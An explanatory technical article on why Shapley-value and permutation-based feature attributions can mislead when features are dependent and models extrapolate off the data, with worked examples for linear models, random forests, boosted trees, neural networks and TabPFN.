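# Misleading Shapley values when features are correlated and models extrapolate

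## How Shapley values divide a prediction among features

Shapley values divide a machine-learning model's prediction among its inputs. Each input receives a number for how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a fair way to split a group's earnings. According to *shapr* (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025), Štrumbelj and Kononenko first applied it to model predictions in 2010, but this use became widely known only in 2017, with a paper by Lundberg and Lee that introduced the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

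The usual way of computing Shapley values can be unreliable when features depend on one another. To run the model without some of the features, the software replaces their values with values from other data, whether or not these fit the remaining features. A health-risk model may then have to predict the risk for a person who is two metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms. The training data contain nobody like that, so they don't constrain the model's output, but the output is still included in the average used to explain the prediction.

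A *feature* is one input variable, such as height or income. A model is a function $f$ that takes a value for each of $d$ features and returns a number, the *prediction*. The *explained instance*, written $x^*$, is the input whose prediction someone wants to understand, such as one patient or one loan application. A Shapley explanation gives $d$ numbers $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$, one per feature, that describe only that prediction, so the same feature can have a large Shapley value for one patient and a value of zero for another.

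### The formula and its properties

To illustrate the underlying game, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, imagine a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. A *coalition* $S$ is a set of employees who turn up, and $v(S)$ is the profit they make. The contribution of employee $i$ to that coalition is the rise in profit when $i$ joins, $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$. This rise varies with the company $i$ keeps (a second cashier adds little on a quiet day), so the Shapley value averages it over all coalitions that $i$ could join:

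$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ players and $|S|$ is the size of the coalition. If the players arrive one at a time in random order, the weight in front of the bracket is the probability that the players who arrive before $i$ are exactly those in $S$. With three players, the weights for player 1 are 1/3 for the empty coalition (player 1 arrives first), 1/3 for $\{2, 3\}$ (player 1 arrives last), and 1/6 each for $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ (player 1 arrives second).

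Four properties make the result attractive as a division of credit:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, so nothing is left over.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a player who never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if two games are added together, so are the shares. For a model that sums the outputs of many decision trees, this allows software to work tree by tree.

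Only the Shapley value has all four properties. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that if symmetry, dummy or additivity is dropped, other ways of dividing the total become possible.

The case for Shapley explanations has relied heavily on the uniqueness result, but it is easy to read too much into it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a version for machine learning using properties they called local accuracy, missingness and consistency. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that the theorem takes $v$ as already fixed, so it gives one answer for each game but leaves the choice of game open. This choice matters because the dummy property guarantees zero to a feature that never changes $v$, which is not necessarily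 the same as a feature that the model ignores. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

### Why a value function is needed

For a company, $v(S)$ is a fact, the profit made when the people in $S$ came to work. A trained model $f$ that takes height, weight and age gives an output only when it has all three numbers, so there is no corresponding fact for height and age alone. The value is easy to settle only when all features are known or none are. With all features known, $v(D)$ is the prediction $f(x^*)$; with none known, a natural choice for $v(\emptyset)$ is the average prediction. The other subsets require a *value function*, a rule for the model's expected output when only the features in $S$ are known.

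The simplest rule replaces each missing feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero, but zero may have no particular meaning. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender coded as 0 or 1. Swapping the codes and adjusting the model so that every prediction stays the same changes the share for gender from 0 to −10. Using the average as the reference value does not always help, since the average of a 0/1 gender code describes no one in the data. Most methods therefore average the model's output over many replacement values, which raises the question of where those values should come from.

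The marginal version draws them from the data at large, without regard to the known features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x^*_S, X_{\text{rest}})\bigr]$$

The known features keep their values from the explained instance, $x^*_S$, and the missing ones, $X_{\text{rest}}$, vary as they do in the whole population. In practice, the software takes a set of background rows, often a sample of the training data, and combines the missing features from each row with the known features of $x^*$. It then runs the model on each of these *hybrid inputs* and averages the outputs. Shapley values computed from these averages are called *marginal Shapley values*. Many papers call them "interventional" because the procedure sets feature values, although it sets only the model's inputs, not the real-world quantities they describe.

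The conditional version draws the missing features from their distribution given the known ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x^*_S\bigr]$$

If the prediction being explained is for a person two metres tall and weight is missing, the conditional version averages over the weights of people of that height, while the marginal version averages over everyone's weights. The conditional version gives *conditional Shapley values*, also called observational or on-manifold Shapley values.

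The two rules agree when the known and missing features are independent. The conditional rule averages the model's outputs over $x_{\text{rest}}$, weighted by the density $p(x_{\text{rest}} \mid x^*_S)$, while the marginal rule weights them by $p(x_{\text{rest}})$. Independence makes these densities equal, so the averages are equal too. If this holds for every coalition, the two rules give the same Shapley values.

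### A worked example

For example, suppose the model $f(x) = 2x_1 + 3x_2$ has two independent features with mean 0. Computing the Shapley values for its prediction at $x^* = (1, -1)$ involves four coalitions.

| Known features | Calculation | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2·0 + 3·0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 2·1 + 3·0 | 2 |
| $x_2$ | 2·0 + 3·(−1) | −3 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 2·1 + 3·(−1) | −1 |

Feature 1 adds 2 − 0 = 2 when it arrives first and −1 − (−3) = 2 when it arrives second, so $\phi_1 = 2$. Feature 2 adds −3 in either position, so $\phi_2 = -3$. The shares sum to −1, the prediction minus the average prediction of 0. In general, for a linear model with independent features, the share of feature $j$ is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean, $\beta_j(x^*_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j])$, as Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) derive in *Explaining individual predictions when features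 are dependent*.

Suppose the model and the instance stay the same, but the features are jointly normal with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The marginal version ignores the correlation and again gives 2 and −3. Under the conditional version, knowing that $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected value of $x_2$ to 0.8, so $v(\{1\})$ becomes 2 + 3·0.8 = 4.4. Likewise, $v(\{2\})$ becomes −3 − 2·0.8 = −4.6. Feature 1 now adds 4.4 if it comes first and 3.6 if it comes second, an average of 4, and feature 2 averages −5.

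Both pairs sum to −1 because the efficiency property holds for either version. A check that the shares add up to the prediction, which SHAP's tree explainer runs by default, therefore cannot show which version was computed.

### The independence assumption in SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values by the conditional version, with $\mathbb{E}[f(z) \mid z_S]$ as the value of a coalition. To calculate it, they assumed that the features are independent, and so replaced the conditional expectation with an expectation over the missing features alone. They optionally also assumed that the model is linear, so that it can be run just once, with the missing features set to their means. They acknowledged that earlier sampling methods had made the same independence assumption.

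The paper defines Shapley values conditionally but calculates them marginally, and the two agree only if the features are independent, as the paper assumes. Kumar and colleagues document this mismatch by listing, for each method, the quantity it defines and the quantity its algorithm approximates. Aas and colleagues consider independent features very rare in observational data, and they warn that strong dependence can make the explanations badly wrong even for a linear model. The marginal calculation survived partly because it is convenient. It needs only background rows, whereas the conditional version requires an estimate of how every set of missing features depends on every set of known ones. Some people also prefer the marginal calculation on principle.

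### What current software computes

Kernel SHAP, a method from the 2017 paper, works with any model. It runs the model on a sample of coalitions and recovers the Shapley values from a weighted linear regression. According to the current documentation of SHAP, the Python package that grew out of the paper, Kernel SHAP simulates a missing feature by replacing it with the values that feature takes in a background dataset, which is the marginal version.

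TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees. SHAP's tree explainer has a setting that determines which values it computes, and the default is "auto". With this default, the explainer computes marginal Shapley values (labelled "interventional") if the user passes background data, and uses a "path-dependent" method if the user passes only the model. The developers added "auto" in version 0.47, released on 5 March 2025 according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), and it is still the documented default. Marginal values were already the default for users with background data when *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) appeared. Gnasso (2026) writes in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* that recent releases default to the marginal version, but this is true only for users who supply background data. The tree explainer in shapiq, another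 Python library, defaults to the path-dependent method.

The path-dependent method sends the explained instance down each tree without filling in missing features from other rows. Where a split uses a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that went each way. This is a rough attempt at computing conditional values. Aas and colleagues found that it captures only part of the dependence between features and can be highly inaccurate, and Jullum and colleagues describe it as often severely biased. Apart from this method, almost all of the main Python and R libraries compute only marginal values, according to a review by Jullum and colleagues. Their own package, shapr, is an exception that they built to compute conditional values.

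### Drawing missing features together or one at a time

Software that draws the missing features without regard to the known ones can draw them together or separately. Suppose a model uses age, height and weight, the explained instance is a six-year-old, and only age is known. If the software takes height and weight from the same background row, it might produce a six-year-old who is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 80 kilograms. That height and weight are consistent with each other, but not with the age. If it takes each from a different row, the height and weight may not fit each other either, as with a six-year-old who is 180 centimetres tall and weighs 12 kilograms.

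Kernel SHAP draws the missing features jointly. For example, according to documentation hosted by ModelOriented, the R package kernelshap takes the background data and overwrites only the columns of the known features, so the values in the remaining columns stay together. Quantitative Input Influence, an earlier method that Kumar and colleagues compare with Kernel SHAP, draws each missing feature from its own distribution. Chen and colleagues call this the product of marginals and suggest that it may be less common because it makes a stronger independence assumption.

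The choice between joint and separate drawing affects even the explanation's starting point, $v(\emptyset)$, where no features are known. Joint drawing returns complete, real rows, so $v(\emptyset)$ is the true average prediction. Separate drawing returns rows as if each column had been shuffled independently. For the model $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, joint drawing gives an average of 0.8 and separate drawing gives 0. The two procedures are identical when only one feature is missing.

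### Dependence without correlation

Papers on this subject often call features "correlated" when they are related in any way, but the marginal and conditional versions differ because of dependence, which is broader than correlation. Correlation measures how well a straight line describes the relation between two features. Zero correlation implies independence when the features are jointly normal, but not in general.

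Kumar and colleagues give an example of features that are uncorrelated but dependent. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be independent standard normal features, and let $X_3 = X_1 X_2$, the kind of feature people often add to help a model pick up an interaction. The first two features determine the third completely, but the covariance of $X_1$ and $X_3$ is $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2 X_2] = \mathbb{E}[X_1^2]\,\mathbb{E}[X_2] = 0$, and the same holds for $X_2$ and $X_3$. Someone who screened these features by their correlations would wrongly conclude that the independence assumption was harmless.

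When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are known for the explained instance $x^* = (1, 2, 2)$, the only possible value of $X_3$ under the conditional version is 2, so $v(\{1,2\})$ equals the prediction and the third feature adds nothing to this coalition. Under the marginal version, the software draws $X_3$ from all its values in the data and runs the model on inputs such as (1, 2, −0.3) or (1, 2, 0.7), which break the rule that generated every training example. The third feature's contribution to this coalition is then the prediction minus the model's average output on these impossible inputs, and it has a weight of one third in $\phi_3$.

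## What models predict where training data is sparse

Each value in a hybrid input comes from a real row, but the combination may be unlike any row in the training data. The *support* is the region of input space where real data occur, and *extrapolation* is prediction at inputs with little or no training data nearby. When the support is thin or curved, many papers call it the data manifold and call inputs outside it off-manifold.

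### How hybrid inputs leave the support

Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9 and the explained instance has $x_1^* = 2$. Among real rows with that value, the second feature has a mean of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} = 0.44$. The marginal version instead draws $x_2$ from the whole population, where its mean is 0, so half of the draws are more than four standard deviations below the mean for those real rows.

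Neither value in the hybrid (2, −1) looks odd by itself. About one row in 44 has a first feature above 2, and about one in six has a second feature below −1. The hybrid is closer to the centre of the data in Euclidean distance than (2, 1.8), a typical real row. It would also pass a check that every feature lies within its observed range.

The *Mahalanobis distance* does pick up the problem. It measures distance relative to the spread of the data in each direction, so a step across the narrow side of the data cloud counts for more than a step along its length. For two standard normal features with correlation $\rho$, its square is

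$$D^2 = \frac{x_1^2 - 2\rho x_1 x_2 + x_2^2}{1 - \rho^2}$$

This gives 4 for (2, 1.8) and 45 for (2, −1), where the density of the data is almost a billion times lower.

In real rows, $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ both average 1 and $x_1 x_2$ averages $\rho$, so $D^2$ averages $(2 - 2\rho^2)/(1 - \rho^2) = 2$ whatever the correlation. If the two values come from different rows, $x_1 x_2$ averages 0 and $D^2$ averages $2/(1 - \rho^2)$, which is 2.7 for a correlation of 0.5, 10.5 for 0.9, and about 100 for 0.99.

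Instances vary widely around these averages. For an instance with $x_1^* = 0$, about 19% of the hybrids fall outside the central ellipse that holds 99% of real rows, compared with about 79% for an instance with $x_1^* = 2$. Shapley values for unusual instances, which may well be the ones people want explained, therefore rely more on extrapolation than those for average instances.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that drawing each missing feature from a different row produces even less realistic inputs than drawing them all from one row. Suppose ten standard normal features have pairwise correlations of 0.9, and five of them are known. The mean squared Mahalanobis distance is 10 for real rows, about 55 if the five missing values come from one row, and about 72 if they come from five different rows. The analysts in the study still rated the explanations from separate drawing as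 the clearest, so readers can't be relied on to notice the problem.

With categorical features, a hybrid input can be impossible as well as rare. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where the known features may include "never married" as the marital status while the software draws "husband" for the relationship. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2019) considers a model that uses both pregnancy status and gender. Shuffling pregnancy status to measure its importance makes the model predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

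Training does not determine a model's output for inputs where training data is sparse. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) illustrates this with a grid in which all the data lie in the diagonal cells, so the model's output in the other cells can change without affecting its accuracy. The output in such regions depends mainly on how that type of model extends the patterns it has found.

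### Linear models

A linear model fits a plane to the data and extends it in every direction. If the true relationship is linear, the plane is right for hybrids too, apart from errors in the estimated coefficients, which matter more away from the data. With $n$ training rows and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the sampling variance of a least-squares prediction is about $\sigma^2(1 + D^2)/n$, where $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance from the centre of the training data. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and 200 training rows, the typical standard error doubles from 0.12$\sigma$ for a real row to 0.24$\sigma$ for a hybrid, which is still small.

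If the true relationship is nonlinear, the plane can be only slightly wrong for real rows but badly wrong for hybrids. Suppose the outcome is $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ plus noise. With a correlation of 0.9, the two features are usually close, and their squared difference averages 0.2. The best linear fit is a constant 0.2, and enough noise would hide the misfit. For hybrids, the squared difference averages 2, ten times what the model predicts.

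Hooker, Mentch and Zhou argue that shuffling features gives misleading importance scores when the features are correlated and the model is flexible, and that neither condition is enough alone. In their simulation with ten features, shuffling ranked the features correctly for linear models despite the correlation. However, the simulated relationship was itself linear, so the linear models were right to extrapolate in a straight line beyond the data.

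### Trees, leaves and potential nearest neighbours

A decision tree splits the input space into boxes by asking a series of questions about single features, such as whether $x_1$ is below 0.4. Each final box is a *leaf*. In a regression tree, the prediction for an input is the average response of the training rows in the same leaf:

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i y_i, \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1/|L(x)| & \text{if row } i \text{ is in } L(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

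Here $L(x)$ is the set of training rows that share a leaf with $x$. The leaves cover the whole space, including the parts without data, so every hybrid lands in some leaf and gets the average response of the training rows there, however far away they are. A random forest averages many such trees, each grown on a different resample of the data. As *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) notes, its prediction is always a weighted average of training responses, so it can't go above the largest response or below the smallest.

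The rows that enter the average depend on where the splits fall. Hooker and colleagues use the term *potential nearest neighbours* for the training rows that could share a leaf with a given input. *Multivariate Gaussian Approximation for Random Forest via Region-based Stabilization* (2024) describes them as a generalisation of ordinary nearest neighbours. A row qualifies if the axis-parallel box with the row and the input at opposite corners contains few other training rows, because a leaf can then cover both corners without holding too many rows.

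For an input in the middle of the data, only nearby rows pass this test, because a box that reaches further contains too many rows. For an input far from the data, most of the box is empty. Suppose two features between 0 and 1 are strongly correlated, so that the data form a narrow band along the diagonal of a square, and the input is (0.9, 0.1), near the bottom right corner. A box from this input to any point on the near edge of the band holds few rows. The input's potential nearest neighbours therefore include rows in which both features are high and rows in which both are low.

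The feature a tree splits on determines which of these neighbours it groups the input with. Suppose the true response is $x_1$. If a tree isolates the corner by splitting on $x_1$, it groups the input with rows where $x_1$ is about 0.9 and predicts about 0.9, which is correct. If it splits on $x_2$, it groups the input with rows where both features are about 0.1 and predicts about 0.1. If half the trees split on each feature, the forest predicts about 0.5.

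Trees split on the irrelevant $x_2$ because it is a good substitute for $x_1$ wherever there are data. Random forests make these splits more common because only a random subset of the features is available at each split. In the R package randomForest, which Hooker and colleagues used in their simulations, the default for a regression with two features is to make one available at each split, so about half of the splits must use $x_2$.

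This also explains the shape of the forest's contours, the lines along which its prediction is constant. If the response is $x_1$, the true contours are vertical. If half of the trees follow $x_1$ and half follow $x_2$, the forest's prediction is close to $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, and its contours are diagonal. Within the band, the two features are nearly equal, so this average is close to $x_1$. It is inaccurate in the corners, where there are no training data to correct it.

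### The two-feature experiment

Hooker and colleagues tested this on simulated data with a known answer. The response was $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, and $x_2$ had no effect on it. Both features were uniform between 0 and 1, and a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.9 linked them. (Such data can be generated by drawing two correlated normal variables and converting each to its percentile.) The noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, so the variance of the signal was about 33 times that of the noise. They simulated 100 datasets of 200 points each and fitted random forests and neural networks with a single layer of 20 hidden units.

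*Permute-and-predict* methods shuffle or replace a feature's values and feed the result to the already trained model. To measure the importance of $x_2$, for example, the software shuffles the $x_2$ column, leaves the other columns unchanged and records how much the prediction error rises. Each shuffled row then combines an $x_2$ value from a different row with its own values for the other features. In one experiment, the data lay along the diagonal of the unit square, but the shuffled points filled the whole square. About a third of the shuffled points fell outside the region that holds 99% of the real data.

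The contours of the average forest were close to vertical only within the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex shape that contains every point), and became more diagonal outside it. A plot of the leaf boundaries of ten randomly chosen trees showed why. In the empty corners, the leaves extended horizontally or vertically from the data at one end of the band, so each tree predicted a local average from that end. In another plot, the researchers moved a point from the bottom left of the square to the bottom right by changing its $x_1$ value. They judged that almost any training point was then a potential nearest neighbour.

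As a result, $x_2$ appeared to matter. When the software shuffles $x_2$, a row at (0.9, 0.9) may move to (0.9, 0.1). Its true expected response is still 0.9, but some trees now predict a much lower value. The error rises, and the method attributes the increase to $x_2$.

As a simplified estimate of the possible effect, suppose the forest had learned exactly $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. Shuffling $x_2$ would raise the mean squared error by about 0.037, which is 15 times the variance of the noise, and shuffling $x_1$ would raise it by about 0.046. The irrelevant feature would seem about four fifths as important as the only relevant one. With the true function, the increases would be 0 for $x_2$ and 0.167 for $x_1$. A real forest does better because it can partly distinguish the features inside the band. Hooker and colleagues show the effect in plots but don't give an importance score for $x_2$ in this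 experiment. The plots establish the mechanism because the true function is known and the errors appear where training data are sparse.

The mechanism explains how an irrelevant feature gains importance from a relevant one, but Hooker and colleagues say it does not explain why two correlated features with equal effects both gain importance, as happened in their ten-feature simulation. They attribute that gain to correlated features jointly carrying a stronger signal and so attracting more splits. They also did not test boosted trees. A boosted model that can consider both features at every split would probably choose $x_1$ more often than a forest does, so $x_2$ should pick up less of the effect.

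### Neural networks

In the experiment, the neural networks' errors mainly varied from one network to the next. Most of the forests were wrong in the same direction, so averaging them did not remove their error. The standard deviation across the 100 networks rose sharply away from the diagonal band, which Hooker and colleagues describe as increased variability. They suspect that it resembles the large swings of high-degree polynomials outside the range of their data, but did not test this. Someone who trains a single network gets one such surface, and its fluctuations in the empty corners raise the apparent importance of whichever feature the software shuffles.

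If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal in every training row, the functions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $3x_1 - 2x_2$ all fit the data about equally well. The data determine how the prediction changes when both features rise together, but barely constrain how it changes when one rises and the other falls. That depends partly on the random starting weights, so models trained on the same data can disagree about it.

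*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) works this out exactly for a linear model with more weights than the data can determine. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes the weights only in directions that occur in the data and leaves the rest of the starting weights as they were. If the starting weights have standard deviation $\alpha$, the variance between trained models at an input $x$ is

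$$\alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

where $P_N x$ is the part of $x$ that lies in directions absent from the training data. If the two features are identical in every training row, $\lVert P_N x \rVert^2$ equals $(x_1 - x_2)^2/2$. This is zero for every real row, so all the models agree there. For the hybrid (2, −1) it is 4.5, and the models' predictions have a standard deviation of about 2.1$\alpha$. The training data determine the directions in which the models can differ, but the size of the differences is proportional to $\alpha$, a setting that the programmer chose before training.

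The shape of the surface further out depends on the network's activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Networks with the common ReLU activation divide the input space into regions and apply a linear formula in each, and the outermost regions extend for ever. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on $f(x) = x^2$ between −3 and 3 and compared three activations. All three fitted the training range almost exactly and departed from the curve just outside it:

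- A ReLU network continues in a straight line with about the slope it had at the edge.
- A sigmoid network levelled off, at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The true value at the edge of the training range is 9.
- A network with GELU, an activation common in the transformers behind language models, grew without limit on both sides, but too slowly. At ±200 it returned about 1,100 and 1,200, where the true value is 40,000.

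A network can extrapolate correctly if the true function has the same form as the network's extrapolation. For example, a ReLU network trained on $|x|$ extrapolates with almost no error if the training range includes the corner at zero. Rocha and colleagues also acknowledge an exception to the pattern of growing errors: Kang and colleagues had found that networks with high-dimensional inputs, such as images, often drift towards a constant prediction as the inputs become less familiar.

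These tests go far beyond the range of a single feature, whereas a hybrid normally keeps every feature within its range. Hybrids therefore lie closer to the training data, and the slopes the network happened to learn in directions where the data vary little are likely to matter more than its behaviour at infinity.

Disagreement between networks does not always grow with distance from the training data, so it can fail to reveal extrapolation. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) found that some groups of networks that model the forces between atoms agreed more closely as inputs moved further beyond the training data. *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) found that a group of networks was overconfident at the border of the training data, and that the largest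 error was not at the point furthest from that data. Close agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction for a hybrid is right.

### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Boosted trees, among the most widely used models for tabular data, add up many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. Once a feature passes its largest training value, raising it further leaves the input in the same outermost cell, so the prediction stays at the value learned at the edge, as *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains. The resulting errors can be large. In *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), XGBoost, a boosting library, was the strongest model for some targets but had an $R^2$ of −12.46 and −113.44 for two others. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average of the test data.)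 The paper traces the failure to a day on which one feature reached 15.3, more than twice its training maximum of 7.5.

Forests and boosted trees also behave differently on hybrids. A boosted model adds up its trees, so it can combine contributions that never occur together in the training data. Suppose the response is $x_1 - x_2$ and the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. In a thousand rows the response will rarely exceed 1.5. A boosted model of single-split trees learns a rising curve for $x_1$ and a falling curve for $x_2$, and their sum at (2, −2) could be close to 4. The true response there is 4, which a forest could not return. If the true response levelled off outside the data, the forest's prediction would be closer.

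*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares models on 114 tables made from mathematical word problems. In each table, a program computes the answer from the inputs. In the harder of two tests, the models were trained on the 80% of rows with the lowest answers and tested on the rest. About 96% of the test answers were above every training answer, but in 82% of the test rows each main input stayed within its training range. Those rows resemble hybrids, in which familiar values form a new combination, except that they still obey the rule that generated the table.

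The table shows results for the 100 problems from a set of school-level questions, each with 102 training rows. An answer counts as exact if rounding it to a whole number gives the correct answer.

| Model | Exact answers, random test rows | Exact answers, highest 20% | Median $R^2$, highest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2.5 (foundation model) | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| TabM (neural network) | 9.8% | 0.3% | −1.18 |
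| RealMLP (neural network) | 4.0% | 0.3% | −4.35 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| Random forest | 4.6% | 0.0% | −4.30 |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| Always the largest training answer | 1.0% | 3.9% | −1.67 |

The boosted trees and the forest did worse than a constant prediction. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to tree ensembles being unable to predict above the largest target value in the training data. That limit holds for forests, but boosted trees can exceed it because they add up the contributions of their trees, although they still did worse than the constant in this test. The two neural networks did not do reliably better than the trees. This counts against the mobile network study's suggestion, based on one dataset, that neural networks are safer for unfamiliar inputs.

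Quadratic regression did well because many of the rules were sums and products, which it can represent. Without the right form, more data helped little on the rows with the highest answers. When Cheng and colleagues increased the size of each table from 32 to 2,048 rows, including the fifth set aside for testing, TabPFN's share of exact answers rose only from 3% to 8% on those rows, compared with 16% to 62% on random test rows.

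TabPFN is a *tabular foundation model*, a network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. It takes the training rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the remaining rows without further training. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine such models on three real datasets in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, using test data from a different population, such as voters in another region. They report that performance generally declined, with gaps of 0.003 to 0.060 in ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). These losses are modest, but the test rows described real people, and a hybrid can be much further from the training data than a voter from another region.

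Controlled tests show more directly how these models predict outside their training data. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) found that the first version did not continue a periodic pattern beyond its training points. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN*, gave version 2 up to 31 points between −1 and 1 from simple functions and had it predict values between −4.5 and 4.5. Outside the training range, its predictions stayed roughly at the level of the last observed response, much as a tree's would. Later versions may behave differently. The positive $R^2$ of version 2.5 in the table suggests that it can at least partly follow a trend beyond the training range.

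Unlike most tree models, TabPFN also indicates when its predictions are uncertain. For a straight line with 31 training points, its 95% prediction intervals averaged 0.4 wide inside the training range and 5.9 outside it, where they contained the true response about 98% of the time. For a quadratic curve, the intervals widened to 11.9 outside the range but contained the true response only 68% of the time. Marginal Shapley values use only the model's point predictions, so a hybrid with a very wide interval has the same weight in the average as a real row with a narrow one.

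## The evidence that permuting correlated features misleads

Most of the evidence that hybrid inputs distort explanations comes from methods simpler and older than SHAP. One of them is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in his 2001 paper on random forests. Researchers have since tested it on simulated data, where they know which features matter. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) is the first version of a widely cited critique. The revised version (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) adds replies to some natural objections.

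### Three permute-and-predict methods

*Permutation importance* is the rise in prediction error when the software shuffles one column of the data. If $L$ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction, such as the squared error), the importance of feature $j$ is

$$\text{VI}_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \Bigl[ L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr) - L\bigl(y_i, f(x_i)\bigr) \Bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the number of rows, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with its value of feature $j$ replaced by its shuffled value. Random forests usually come with an *out-of-bag* version, which tests each tree only on rows that were not used to train it.

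A *partial dependence plot* shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. To find the height of the curve at a value $x$, the software sets feature $j$ to $x$ in every row and averages the predictions:

$$\text{PD}_j(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i^{x,j})$$

An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot shows the same predictions before averaging, with one curve for each row:

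$$\text{ICE}_{i,j}(x) = f(x_i^{x,j})$$

In a health-risk model, the ICE curve for a two-metre-tall person covers every weight in the data, including 30 kilograms. The partial dependence curve is the average of everyone's ICE curves. It is also used in every marginal Shapley value, because if the background rows are the training data, $\text{PD}_j(x^*_j)$ is $v(\{j\})$, the value of the coalition containing only feature $j$.

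All three methods work with any model and need no retraining or tuning. Permutation scores and partial dependence curves are also fairly stable because they rely on averages. Hooker and colleagues add that the intuitive appeal of these methods may give people too much confidence in them.

### Two sources of error

Permutation importance can be misleading even when the model matches the true function exactly. Shuffling a feature varies it while the others stay fixed, so the score depends on the function's values at combinations that may never occur. Take the function $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ from the previous section, with standard normal features. If the features are independent, the function has a variance of 8, and shuffling $x_1$ raises the mean squared error by 12. With a correlation of 0.9, the variance among real rows falls to 0.08 because the two features are nearly always close, but shuffling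 still raises the error by 11.3, about 140 times the variance to be explained.

Hooker and colleagues regard this effect as inescapable and leave the analyst to decide whether such a score suits the purpose. They are more concerned about cases where the analyst has only an estimate of the function, such as a trained forest. The score computed from the forest then estimates the score that the true function would give, and it can be badly biased if the forest's predictions for the shuffled rows are wrong.

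A linear true function isolates this bias because its permutation importance depends only on each feature's coefficient and spread, however strongly the features are correlated. If a trained model's scores change as the correlation rises, the change must come from the model.

### Linear models as a control

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns a linear model that the analyst has fitted by least squares, with estimated coefficients $\hat\beta_j$. Its expected permutation importance over all possible shuffles is

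$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{VI}_j] = 2N\,\hat\beta_j^2\,s_j^2$$

Here $s_j^2$ is the variance of feature $j$, its average squared distance from its mean across the $N$ training rows. Gregorutti and colleagues had already published this result in 2015. The proof in Hooker and Mentch takes the rise in squared error for one row and splits it in two:

$$\bigl(f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr)^2 + 2\bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\bigl(f(x_i) - f(x_i^{\pi,j})\bigr)$$

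Least squares residuals sum to zero and are uncorrelated with every feature in the training data, so the term containing the residual averages to zero over the rows and shuffles. In the remaining term, every feature except $j$ cancels, which leaves $\hat\beta_j^2$ times the squared difference between two randomly matched values of feature $j$. On average, that squared difference is twice the feature's variance, which gives the factor of 2.

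No other feature appears in the formula, so correlations don't directly affect the score. By the same theorem, the partial dependence curve is a straight line with slope $\hat\beta_j$, and the ICE curves are parallel lines with the same slope.

Linear models serve as a control because the software runs them on the same unrealistic rows as a random forest. If those rows alone spoiled the feature ranking, it would be wrong for linear models too. This is the basis for the claim that correlation seriously distorts the ranking only when the model is also flexible, a combination that Hooker and colleagues describe as very common in practice.

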